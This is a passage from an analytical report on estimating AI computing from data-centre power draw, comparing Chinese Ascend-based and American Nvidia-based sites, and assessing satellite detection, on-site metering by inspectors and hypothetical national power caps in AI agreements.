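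The 160,000 chips would equal about 81,000 H100e and need roughly 290 MW of IT power. Horinger already has the same number of H100e on 170 MW. If the whole gigawatt were IT power, it would support about 274,000 H100e of Ascend 950DTs or about 1.1 million H100e of GB200 racks. If the gigawatt were instead the whole facility's load and peak PUE were 1.4, the Ascend figure would fall to about 196,000.

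DeepSeek is unlikely to fill the site with 950DTs soon. Using a gigawatt of IT power would take about 560,000 of them, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026. Bloomberg reported that shortages of advanced memory could limit output to the low hundreds of thousands, and that DeepSeek's order alone could take more than a year to fill. For now, Huawei's production limits such a site's computing more than electricity does. The site's total computing will depend more on the chips DeepSeek puts in the other 700 MW or so than on the Ascends it has planned.

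### What could narrow the gap

Licensed Nvidia chips would help China narrow the gap most quickly. An H200 server does about 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the Atlas 950, based on the Atlas's cabinet figure. But Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and an H200 fleet would fall further behind as American companies installed newer chips.

Software could also make a large difference. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same response speed. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so it probably has more room to improve. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories, which are short of computing, could help Huawei find and fix its weak points. Huawei has opened much of CANN to outside developers and used part of the 950's silicon to support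 the programming style that CUDA uses.

Some of these gains would also help Nvidia, since better ways of serving models often work on both companies' chips. Huawei's very large systems also require more of their software. In an Atlas 950, traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so programs have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

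LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking layers of logic, is the change most likely to affect the efficiency of the chips themselves. Signals can take short vertical paths instead of long wires across the chip, which saves energy. Huawei reports that its first phone chip built this way, made in 2026, used 41% less power and had 54% more transistors per unit of area. If an Ascend chip did the same work on 41% less power, it would do about 1.7 times as much per watt.

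Results from a phone chip that draws about 10 watts may not carry over to AI chips, which are much harder to cool when stacked. A defect in either layer can also ruin the whole stack. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized chips work, about 12% of full-size AI processors would, and about 1% of two-layer stacks. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until the 990 in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman is expected to use stacked logic two years earlier. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, but Epoch AI expects such a chip to remain less power-efficient than one made on that process.

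## What can be inferred about computing from a facility's power draw?

Analysts can infer little about a facility's computing from its power draw until they know which chips it contains. Outside analysts can often estimate the power of a large AI data centre to within a factor of 1.4, but computing per megawatt differs about sevenfold between sites in Epoch AI's dataset, mostly because Epoch AI believes the sites contain different chips.

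### Estimating the load

Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling units visible in satellite images. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it covers. An analyst who starts from a substation or a meter instead has to divide the facility's total power by PUE to get IT power.

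The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling for seven cooling towers at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW of cooling under standard conversions.

According to the product specifications, real cooling capacity can be double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit those estimates, which makes the comparison a weaker test of its accuracy.

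Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Photographs also help show whether a building is running. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI looked for coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans are turning, and for water vapour above the towers. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a December 2025 image of a site in Hebei province with snow in some of the fan holes. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those units were probably off.

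Analysts check their estimates against other available evidence. For the OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of total power per building after comparing six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Less evidence is available for Chinese sites. Many Chinese substations are inside buildings, and the amount of paperwork regulators publish varies widely between countries. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Other analysts would therefore find it hard to repeat the work exactly.

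Grid records would be more direct, if an observer could get them. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large cold stores and some factories, like data centres, have a high load that barely changes between day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

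A meter also records consumption, which averages 60–80% of capacity. If Horinger has 170 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site has a capacity of about 238 MW, and its metered consumption would average 143 to 190 MW. An analyst who mistook that average for IT power would get close to 170 MW by luck, because including the power used for cooling roughly offsets ignoring the unused capacity.

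### From load to computing at Horinger

Three AI buildings at Horinger were running by August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they have 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, or about 476 H100e per megawatt.

An observer who knew only the 170 MW could easily estimate much more computing than Epoch AI does. A common rule of thumb, 1,000 H100e per megawatt, gives 170,000 H100e, about twice Epoch AI's figure. Assuming Blackwell racks that draw 145 kW each gives about 213,000 H100e, or 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure.

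The rule of thumb gives too high a figure even for H100s. By Epoch AI's multipliers, an H100 needs about 1.27 kW with its share of the server, and about 1.45 kW with network and other IT equipment included. A megawatt of IT power therefore supports about 690 H100s. The rule's figure falls between those for the H100 and Blackwell generations, so it may be tolerable for an American company with both, but no Chinese site in Epoch AI's dataset comes near it.

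Epoch AI's 81,000 is an estimate of Horinger's computing, based on the reported number of chips that the buildings can hold, scaled by the area's rack occupancy. Epoch AI assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs and 910Bs because Huawei owns the site. Dividing 81,000 by 170 therefore mostly gives back the efficiency that Epoch AI assumed for Ascend servers, so it doesn't independently check the conversion factor. The satellite images would look the same if the halls held different chips that produced the same amount of heat.

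Revisions to the dataset show how much its estimates depend on the assumed chips. *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI lowered its estimates for Horinger from 184 to 170 MW of IT power and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e of computing. The latest high-resolution image was from August, so the revision probably came from changed assumptions rather than new observations of the site.

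The revision for Huawei's campus at Wuhu was much larger. Its estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimated computing fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Epoch AI had cut its estimate of the number of 910Cs from about 101,000 to 23,000 and added older 910Bs, newer 950PRs and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20s. The H20s make up nearly half the chips at Wuhu but only about a quarter of the computing. The revision lowered the site's conversion factor from 487 to 269 H100e per megawatt in a single day.

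### Abilene, where the owners disclosed more

Epoch AI has much better evidence for Abilene. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 1,019,000 H100e and 824 MW of IT power in November 2026. That is about 1,237 H100e per megawatt, 2.6 times the figure for Horinger.

At Abilene, the chip and power figures come from separate disclosures. Crusoe, the campus's developer, said each building would have 50,000 Blackwell chips. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, which matches Crusoe's earlier power figure. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.53 H100e, so a building supports roughly 1,230 H100e per megawatt, close to the 1,255 implied by the usual estimate of a GB200 rack's power.

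Abilene is an exception even among American sites. For OpenAI's other planned Stargate sites in the United States, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates computing by multiplying power by the general trend in chip efficiency. The Abilene check also covers only the chips' rated speed, and the companies' statements don't show how busy the chips are.

The table sets Horinger and Abilene beside other sites in the dataset. The chips are Epoch AI's estimates, apart from the disclosure at Abilene.

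| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (United States) | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,395 |
| Abilene (United States) | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 (United States) | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Omaha (United States) | Four types of Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Bayin Ulanqab (China) | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
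| Horinger (China) | Ascend 910C, 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Wuhu (China) | Ascend 910B, 910C, 950PR; Nvidia H20 | 197 | 53,000 | 269 |
| Zhangbei (China) | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 189 |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost exactly the same power, but Horinger has 2.5 times as much computing. Using a single factor to convert power to computing would also be wrong for American sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists chips from several generations. The site supports about 40% less computing per megawatt than Lake Mariner, which has only newer chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, about the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, gives a factor close to Abilene's.

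Estimates of computing per megawatt differ even for the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* assumes only 910Cs at a site in Inner Mongolia and estimates 17% more computing per megawatt than at Horinger. Only 7% of Horinger's chips are less efficient 910Bs, so other assumptions about the two sites probably account for most of the difference. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner of the chips at Bayin Ulanqab but marks this as a speculative guess.

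### When the chips are better than assumed

An analyst who assumes a site uses Ascend chips when it uses Nvidia chips will underestimate its computing. If Horinger's 170 MW supplied Blackwell chips, the site would have about 210,000 H100e, 2.6 times the Ascend-based estimate of 81,000. With H200s, it would have about 117,000 H100e, 1.4 times the estimate.

This error is unlikely at Horinger, because Huawei has a strong incentive to fill its own campus with its own chips. It is more likely at sites that serve internet companies, which still buy Nvidia chips when they can. If the chips at Bayin Ulanqab were Nvidia Blackwells, the site would have about 273,000 H100e of computing instead of 123,000.

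There is some evidence that Chinese developers have planned sites around chips they could not legally import. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes a plan for one cluster of about 80,500 H100s and H200s, which would need roughly 117 MW of IT power. An analyst who applied Horinger's factor to 117 MW would estimate about 56,000 H100e, which is 31% too low. The plans do not prove that the chips arrived, and Chinese operators tend to disclose little about their hardware.

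Official figures can be ambiguous too. The article reports a Chinese government statement that a data centre in Xinjiang provides 24,000 PFLOP/s, which it says is equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion is correct if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, but if it refers to 16-bit, the site has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

Mistakes about a facility's chips can distort an estimate of its computing more than mistakes about its power draw. The table uses the 170 MW estimate for Horinger throughout, with only the assumed hardware changing. The last column allows the true power to differ from the estimate by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

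| Assumed chips | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e at 170 MW | H100e at 121–238 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 189 | 32,000 | 23,000–45,000 |
| The mix at Wuhu | 269 | 46,000 | 33,000–64,000 |
| Ascend 910C and some 910B | 476 | 81,000 | 58,000–113,000 |
| H100 or H200 | 689 | 117,000 | 84,000–164,000 |
| Blackwell | 1,237 | 210,000 | 150,000–294,000 |

The lowest estimate for Blackwell is higher than the highest for Ascend, so better satellite images would do little to show how much computing a site holds if it could be using either chip. But the range for Ascend overlaps with those for H100s and for Wuhu's mix, so power estimates and chip identification both matter when the candidate chips are closer in efficiency.

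### Mixed fleets

A state's whole fleet usually contains several kinds of chip. Its conversion factor is an average of the factors for each kind, weighted by the share of power that each uses:

fleet factor = (power share of chip A × factor of A) + (power share of chip B × factor of B) + …

The weights have to be shares of power rather than of the number of chips, because a Blackwell chip with its supporting equipment draws more than twice as much power as an H20.

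Suppose a state has 1,000 MW of IT power for AI, and analysts disagree about the hardware. The shares below are invented, and the factors come from the previous table.

| Share of power | H100e on 1,000 MW |
|---|---|
| Half Ascend 910C, half H20 | 332,000 |
| All Ascend 910C | 476,000 |
| Half Ascend 910C, 30% H200, 20% Blackwell | 692,000 |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest. With these factors, each 10% of power that goes to Blackwell chips instead of Ascends adds about 76,000 H100e, or 16% of the all-Ascend total. A small number of smuggled or licensed chips can therefore noticeably change a national estimate.

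Data on chip supply can rule out some mixes of chips. China probably bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which by Epoch AI's multipliers would need about 1,250 MW of IT power, so H20s can't account for much more of the country's AI load than that. The same check applies to announcements of very large sites, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. If the gigawatt is IT power and the chips are 910Cs, the site would need about 600,000 of them, equal to roughly three-quarters of the around 812,000 AI chips that the article reports Huawei shipped in the previous year. The site is more likely to be only partly full, or to use other Chinese companies' chips as well.

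Adding up the known sites is a poor substitute for a national total. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered about 46% of the world's deployed AI computing in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The dataset concentrates on large sites, and the many smaller ones could together hold a significant amount of computing.

### Metering the chips themselves

Inspectors with access to a building could measure the chips' electricity use directly. Baker and colleagues discuss this as a form of compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much computing a site did and check whether the operator's declared jobs explain it. In one version, they record the power of the AI chips over time and multiply it by the chips' efficiency:

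total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the chips' power in watts at time t, and E(t) is their efficiency in FLOP/s per watt. The integral adds up their product over the period. The formula is similar to the multiplication at the start of this report, but it lets efficiency change over time. It uses measured chip power, so it needs no estimate of cooling or idle time.

E(t) is difficult to infer from a power reading alone because the same reading could come from different chips and workloads. An H100 that draws 700 watts for a day and runs at full speed does about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 8-bit. An H100 that spent most of the day waiting for memory might do a tenth of the 16-bit figure while still drawing a good deal of power. H20s drawing a combined 700 watts over the same day would do at most 2.2 × 10^19 operations in 16-bit arithmetic.

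Baker and colleagues give several reasons why inspectors can't simply look up a chip's efficiency. Utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Part of a chip's power goes to arithmetic and depends mainly on the number of bits. Some goes to moving data to and from memory, and some leaks away even when parts of the chip are idle. Raising the clock speed increases operations proportionally but usually increases power by more. Temperature and wear also affect efficiency. When Meta trained Llama 3, training throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

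In training, chips repeat some calculations because that can be faster than fetching stored results from memory. An inspector who counts every operation will therefore get a higher total than the model mathematically requires, and has to allow for the difference when checking the operator's declaration.

Inspectors may therefore end up with several possible totals, such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model in a certain way and another if it was answering users. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those jobs. Baker and colleagues show how this can go wrong when servers differ. Suppose that in a given time one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare that the first server ran A and the second ran B, for 100 operations each, when they actually ran the opposite jobs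 and did 200 each. Inspectors can prevent this by rejecting declarations that match jobs to servers so inefficiently.

A state with a mixed fleet is more likely to have such servers. An H20 and a CloudMatrix, for example, are better at different jobs. Inspectors would have to know which chips each server contains and how much power it uses.

The manufacturer's specifications may also be unreliable, because, as Baker and colleagues note, a chip supplier could collude with the operator, especially if both are from the same country. If a data sheet understated a chip's speed, the estimate of the facility's computing would be too low. Inspectors could compare the chip with a known reference chip or, for a more precise answer, take one apart and scan its layers. The risk matters more for states that rely on domestic chips, because foreign inspectors have fewer independent tests of those chips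 to check against.

Power meters are easier to install further from the chips, but they then measure the chips' power less accurately. Measuring each chip precisely could require changing the server's design. A few standard electricity meters might be enough for a whole data centre, but inspectors would then have to subtract the power used by cooling equipment, ordinary processors and network switches. This subtraction is particularly awkward when comparing unequal chips, because a CloudMatrix needs more supporting equipment per unit of computing than an Nvidia rack does.

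Inspectors could also try to recognise workloads from their patterns of power use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same hardware.

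### How much computing can satellites miss?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. They equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100e.

How small a site can be and still stand out depends on its cooling equipment. A 10 MW site usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Large cooling towers look out of place on its building, which may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site of about 1 MW can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. At about 0.1 MW, the equipment fits in a 12-metre container and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

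The satellite evidence comes mainly from one classifier, which Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

The conversion to 10,000 H100e uses a data sheet for Nvidia's H100 server, but the detection limit is an amount of heat, so the number of H100e below it depends on the hardware. The table counts the power of the complete computing system but not the rest of the building. The Rubin row assumes that a Rubin rack draws one to two times as much power as a GB200 rack.

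| Hardware | H100e in 10 MW | Power needed for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 servers | 2,100 | 49 MW |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 3,200 | 31 MW |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 5,400 | 18 MW |
| H100 servers | 7,800 | 13 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 12,500 | 8 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin racks | 22,000–44,000 | 2–5 MW |

A state with Blackwell chips can have 12,500 H100e at a site just under the limit, 2.3 times as many as a state with CloudMatrix systems. A site with 10,000 H100e would be below the limit with Blackwell and well above it with CloudMatrix. If the true limit were 5 MW, the numbers in the middle column would halve, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

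The difference in computing per megawatt also affects how many sites a state would need to hide a larger amount. Hiding 100,000 H100e in sites of about 10 MW would take eight sites with Blackwell chips and 19 with CloudMatrix systems. More sites mean more staff and suppliers, and so more chances for somebody to report them. Scher and Thiergart note that advances in distributed training could let many data centres work together on one model, so computing split across sites could still be useful.

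Export controls therefore make it harder for the restricted state to hide a given amount of computing. They may also make its chips harder to identify, because smuggled chips leave fewer public records. In the United States, company disclosures and permits often reveal large sites before they open, but a state trying to conceal a site would probably not publish such documents.

Deliberate concealment could also hide larger sites from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to hide 100,000 H100e in one place, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They use chip supply to set a rough upper limit on hidden computing. Of 20.2 million AI chips sold worldwide, analysts have traced 15.7 million to a company, and many of the rest are probably traceable, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather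 than individual chips, since Epoch AI gives a total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. A million H100e would need about 800 MW with Blackwell racks, or about 1,840 MW with CloudMatrix systems.

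## What would a power cap do when the parties' chips differ?

A power cap holds back only a party that has more chips than the cap lets it run. Based on the chips Huawei and Nvidia are making in 2026, a cap of 3 to 9 gigawatts (GW) on each country would limit the United States but not China, which would run out of chips before it reached the cap. A cap below about 2 GW would limit both, leaving the United States with roughly three times China's computing. Such caps are largely hypothetical, because almost every published proposal limits operations or chips instead.

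### The units in published proposals

Most proposals for an international agreement limit the computing used to train a model by setting a threshold in FLOP and regulating any AI that exceeds it, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training above 10^26 FLOP, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. The proposed agreements generally set lower thresholds.

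Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four set thresholds, all in FLOP, FLOP/s or numbers of H100s, while the others focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP but limit processing speed to 10^19 FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre proposes the same ceiling for runs, with a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s.

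Five of the eight proposals include monitoring of power consumption, always as a way to find hidden data centres. None of them limits power.

The table converts the limits into megawatts. A limit in FLOP becomes the power needed to reach it in 90 days at 35% utilisation, and a limit in FLOP/s becomes the power of a system with that peak speed. All figures assume 16-bit arithmetic.

| Limit | GB200 NVL72 racks | CloudMatrix 384 systems |
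|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.3 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 MW | 7 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 300 MW | 680 MW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 8 MW | 19 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 81 MW | 186 MW |

A national cap of 1 GW would be much looser than any of these limits. A 90-day run using the whole gigawatt could reach about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP with GB200 racks or 1.5 × 10^27 with CloudMatrix systems. A cap low enough to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP would be well under a megawatt and would shut down a country's AI industry. A power cap could slow the growth of AI, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on individual training runs.

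Al Ramiah and colleagues chose FLOP and FLOP/s because both are objective and measure something that every advanced model needs. They consider memory speed and link bandwidth useful for detailed checks but too complex and variable to serve as a trigger. A limit measured in operations lets parties with different chips train models of the same size, although the party with less efficient chips pays for more electricity.

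The MIRI draft would also allow no more than 16 H100e of chips to stay together outside a monitored facility. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on the draft, links this limit to the FLOP thresholds. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They would draw about 20 kW, including their share of the server's power, and Ascend 910Cs providing the same computing would draw about 30 kW. Neither load would show up in satellite images or grid records.

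The US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, let most countries each import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That quota equalled about 50,000 H100s, whose servers would have needed about 64 MW. Blackwell chips with the same total TPP would have needed only about 40 MW. A power cap would instead fix the power and let the amount of computing vary with the type of chip.

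### Limits and triggers in megawatts

Very few proposals limit power itself. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres can be built, but gives no number. It calls the limit coarse but verifiable, and argues that it would still cause a significant delay because self-improving AI would depend on massive additions to capacity. States would declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, account for processors and memory, and accept inspections.

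Because this limit covers only additions, each country could keep the power it already has and fill it with newer chips. The post's proposal would also let other countries build more, which would give American and Chinese companies a reason to put data centres there. The declaration threshold is so high that a 900 MW site would not have to be declared, although it could hold about 1.1 million H100e of Blackwell chips or 490,000 H100e of CloudMatrix systems.

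A power limit does have an advantage over a threshold for training runs, because it also covers inference. A data centre that serves users draws power even if it never trains a model. *Beyond Training* argues that training thresholds are a useful first filter but don't govern what happens once a model is finished.

American bills use megawatts to decide which data centres they cover. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders drafted, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a 20 MW site has about 16.7 MW of IT power, enough for about 21,000 H100e of Blackwell chips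 or 9,000 H100e of CloudMatrix systems.

The AI data centre moratorium bill is unlikely to advance in the House or the Senate, according to PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June 2026. Another Senate bill, S.5054, would require data centres with a power demand of 25 MW or more to make disclosures, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

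Washington and Beijing have not publicly moved towards a power limit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a November 2026 agreement on human control over military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement doesn't affect the two countries' competition in AI.

### When a cap binds

Suppose an agreement caps the IT power of each party's AI systems. A party's computing is then the smaller of two amounts:

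computing = min(cap × conversion factor, peak computing of the chips it owns)

A power cap reduces a party's computing if the party's chips need more power than the cap allows. A 100 MW cap would allow about 690 GB200 racks, which provide about 124,000 PFLOP/s, or about 179 CloudMatrix systems, which provide about 54,000. A party with only 100 CloudMatrix systems would draw about 56 MW, so the cap would not affect it.

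A single training run shows the same difference. To do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, a cluster needs this peak speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 7.78 million seconds) ≈ 36,700 PFLOP/s

That takes about 30 MW with GB200 racks and 68 MW with CloudMatrix systems. If the Nvidia cluster reached 40% utilisation and the Huawei cluster 30%, the figures would be 26 and 80 MW. If the Nvidia cluster trained in FP8 while the Ascends had to use 16-bit arithmetic, with both at 35% utilisation, they would be 15 and 68 MW.

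A power cap limits the speed of a run but not its size, because a party willing to wait could still finish it. With 50 MW, the same run would take 53 days on GB200 racks and 123 days on CloudMatrix systems.

For a national cap, the number of chips matters as much as their efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100e. These chips would need about 1.6 GW if they used as much power per H100e as the CloudMatrix, or about 3.2 GW if they used as much as Epoch AI projects for the new Ascend 950 building at Horinger.

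The expected mix of chips gives a figure between these two. Epoch AI's estimate includes 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs. At 1.46 kW for each 910C and 1.56 kW for each 950, they would need about 2.3 GW, which gives 383 H100e per megawatt. The 1.56 kW figure is a maximum, and the 950PR may use less because it has slower memory.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e. At 2 kW per chip, they would need about 12 GW. At the GB200's power per H100e, they would need about 18 GW, which is probably too high because some of the chips are newer and more efficient than the GB200.

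The next table assumes that half of Nvidia's output goes to American data centres and is as efficient as GB200 racks, and that China has only Huawei's 2026 output. It ignores older chips on both sides.

| Cap on each country | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio | Country that the cap limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.3 | 0.38 | 3.3 | Both |
| 2 GW | 2.5 | 0.77 | 3.3 | Both |
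| 3 GW | 3.8 | 0.88 | 4.3 | United States |
| 5 GW | 6.3 | 0.88 | 7.1 | United States |
| 10 GW | 11.5 | 0.88 | 13 | Neither |

Without a cap, the United States would have 13 times as much computing as China. As the cap gets tighter, the ratio falls until it equals the gap in efficiency between the two countries' chips, and further tightening doesn't change it. That minimum is uncertain. It would be 2.3 if all the Chinese chips were as efficient as a CloudMatrix, and about 4 if they all matched Huawei's figures for the Ascend 950.

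Older chips would make the cap bind sooner. The servers for China's roughly 1.5 million H20s need about 1.1 GW but add only 224,000 H100e. Including the H20s, China's chips would need about 3.4 GW, so a 3 GW cap would bind. Chinese operators would probably switch off some H20s first, or keep them for inference.

American companies could also choose which chips to power. If they had enough of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips to fill a 1 GW cap, and a Rubin rack drew one to two times as much power as a GB200 rack, they would have 2.2 to 4.4 million H100e. That is 6 to 11 times China's 383,000, close to the ratio without a cap. A tight cap may therefore narrow the gap very little once Rubin chips become plentiful.

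A party with surplus chips can also raise its conversion factor by running each chip at lower power. Operators already do this, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which argues that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI development. When planning a cluster, they assume a lower power limit for each chip so that more chips fit into the power budget. If a 20% lower limit made each chip 10% slower, the operator could run 25% more chips and get 12.5% more computing from the same power. The actual trade-off varies with the workload. A party that is short of chips can't use this method.

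The effect of a cap also depends on what it measures. If it covered the whole facility, more efficient cooling would leave more power for computing. With a peak PUE of 1.2 in the United States and 1.4 in China, the minimum ratio in the table would rise from 3.3 to 3.8. If the cap covered average consumption instead of capacity, a party could install more equipment than the cap seems to allow, because data centres rarely run at full capacity.

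### If China had a large stock of its own chips

China's position under a cap would change if its factories produced many more chips. If Huawei repeated its 2026 output every year and kept all the chips running, the chips would need 2.3 GW after one year, 4.6 GW after two and 6.9 GW after three. In the third year, they would need more power than a 5 GW cap allows.

Epoch AI also calculates an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in a single year. At the Ascend 950's efficiency, these chips would need 37 to 56 GW. If Huawei doubled its chips' computing per megawatt by then, they would still need 19 to 28 GW.

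A 10 GW cap would clearly bind in this case. China could run only 3.2 to 6.5 million H100e, leaving about half to four-fifths of that year's chips without power. The United States would have 22 to 44 million H100e with Rubin racks, roughly 3 to 14 times as much as China.

The effect on the gap between the countries would then differ greatly from the 2026 example. Epoch AI calculates that even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level until 2030, it would be about seven times Huawei's in this optimistic case. A power cap could therefore reduce or increase the American lead in computing.

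When an equal power cap limits both countries, the gap in their computing matches the gap in their computing per megawatt. Without a cap, it matches the gap in their total stocks of working chips. A cap therefore narrows the gap only if the country with less efficient chips is further behind in total computing than in computing per megawatt. That is true of China in 2026 but may not be in 2030.

### The value of better chips

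A power cap changes which chips are worth having. While a country is short of chips, every extra chip adds computing. Once power is the limit, an extra chip helps only if it is more efficient than one already running, and the operator has to switch off less efficient chips to free up power for it.

The table shows how much computing one more chip would add to a large Chinese fleet of Ascend 950DTs, assuming that 950DT systems provide about 323 H100e per megawatt.

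| Added chip | H100e gained when chips are scarce | H100e gained when power is capped |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 0 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 7.5–8.2 |

A smuggled or licensed chip adds less computing under a power cap than without one, because it displaces chips that would otherwise be running. But additional Ascends of the same kind add nothing under the cap. If a country can no longer increase its computing by making more of its own chips, foreign chips become much more valuable relative to domestic ones.

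Export licences would matter more under a cap for the same reason. The roughly 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips that the United States had approved by May 2026 have about as much computing as Huawei's whole 2026 output of Ascends, but their servers would need only about 1.1 GW, compared with 2.3 GW for the Ascends. Under a 2 GW cap, adding the approved chips would raise China's computing from 0.77 million to about 1.2 million H100e. Filling the whole 2 GW with H200s would raise it to about 1.6 million.

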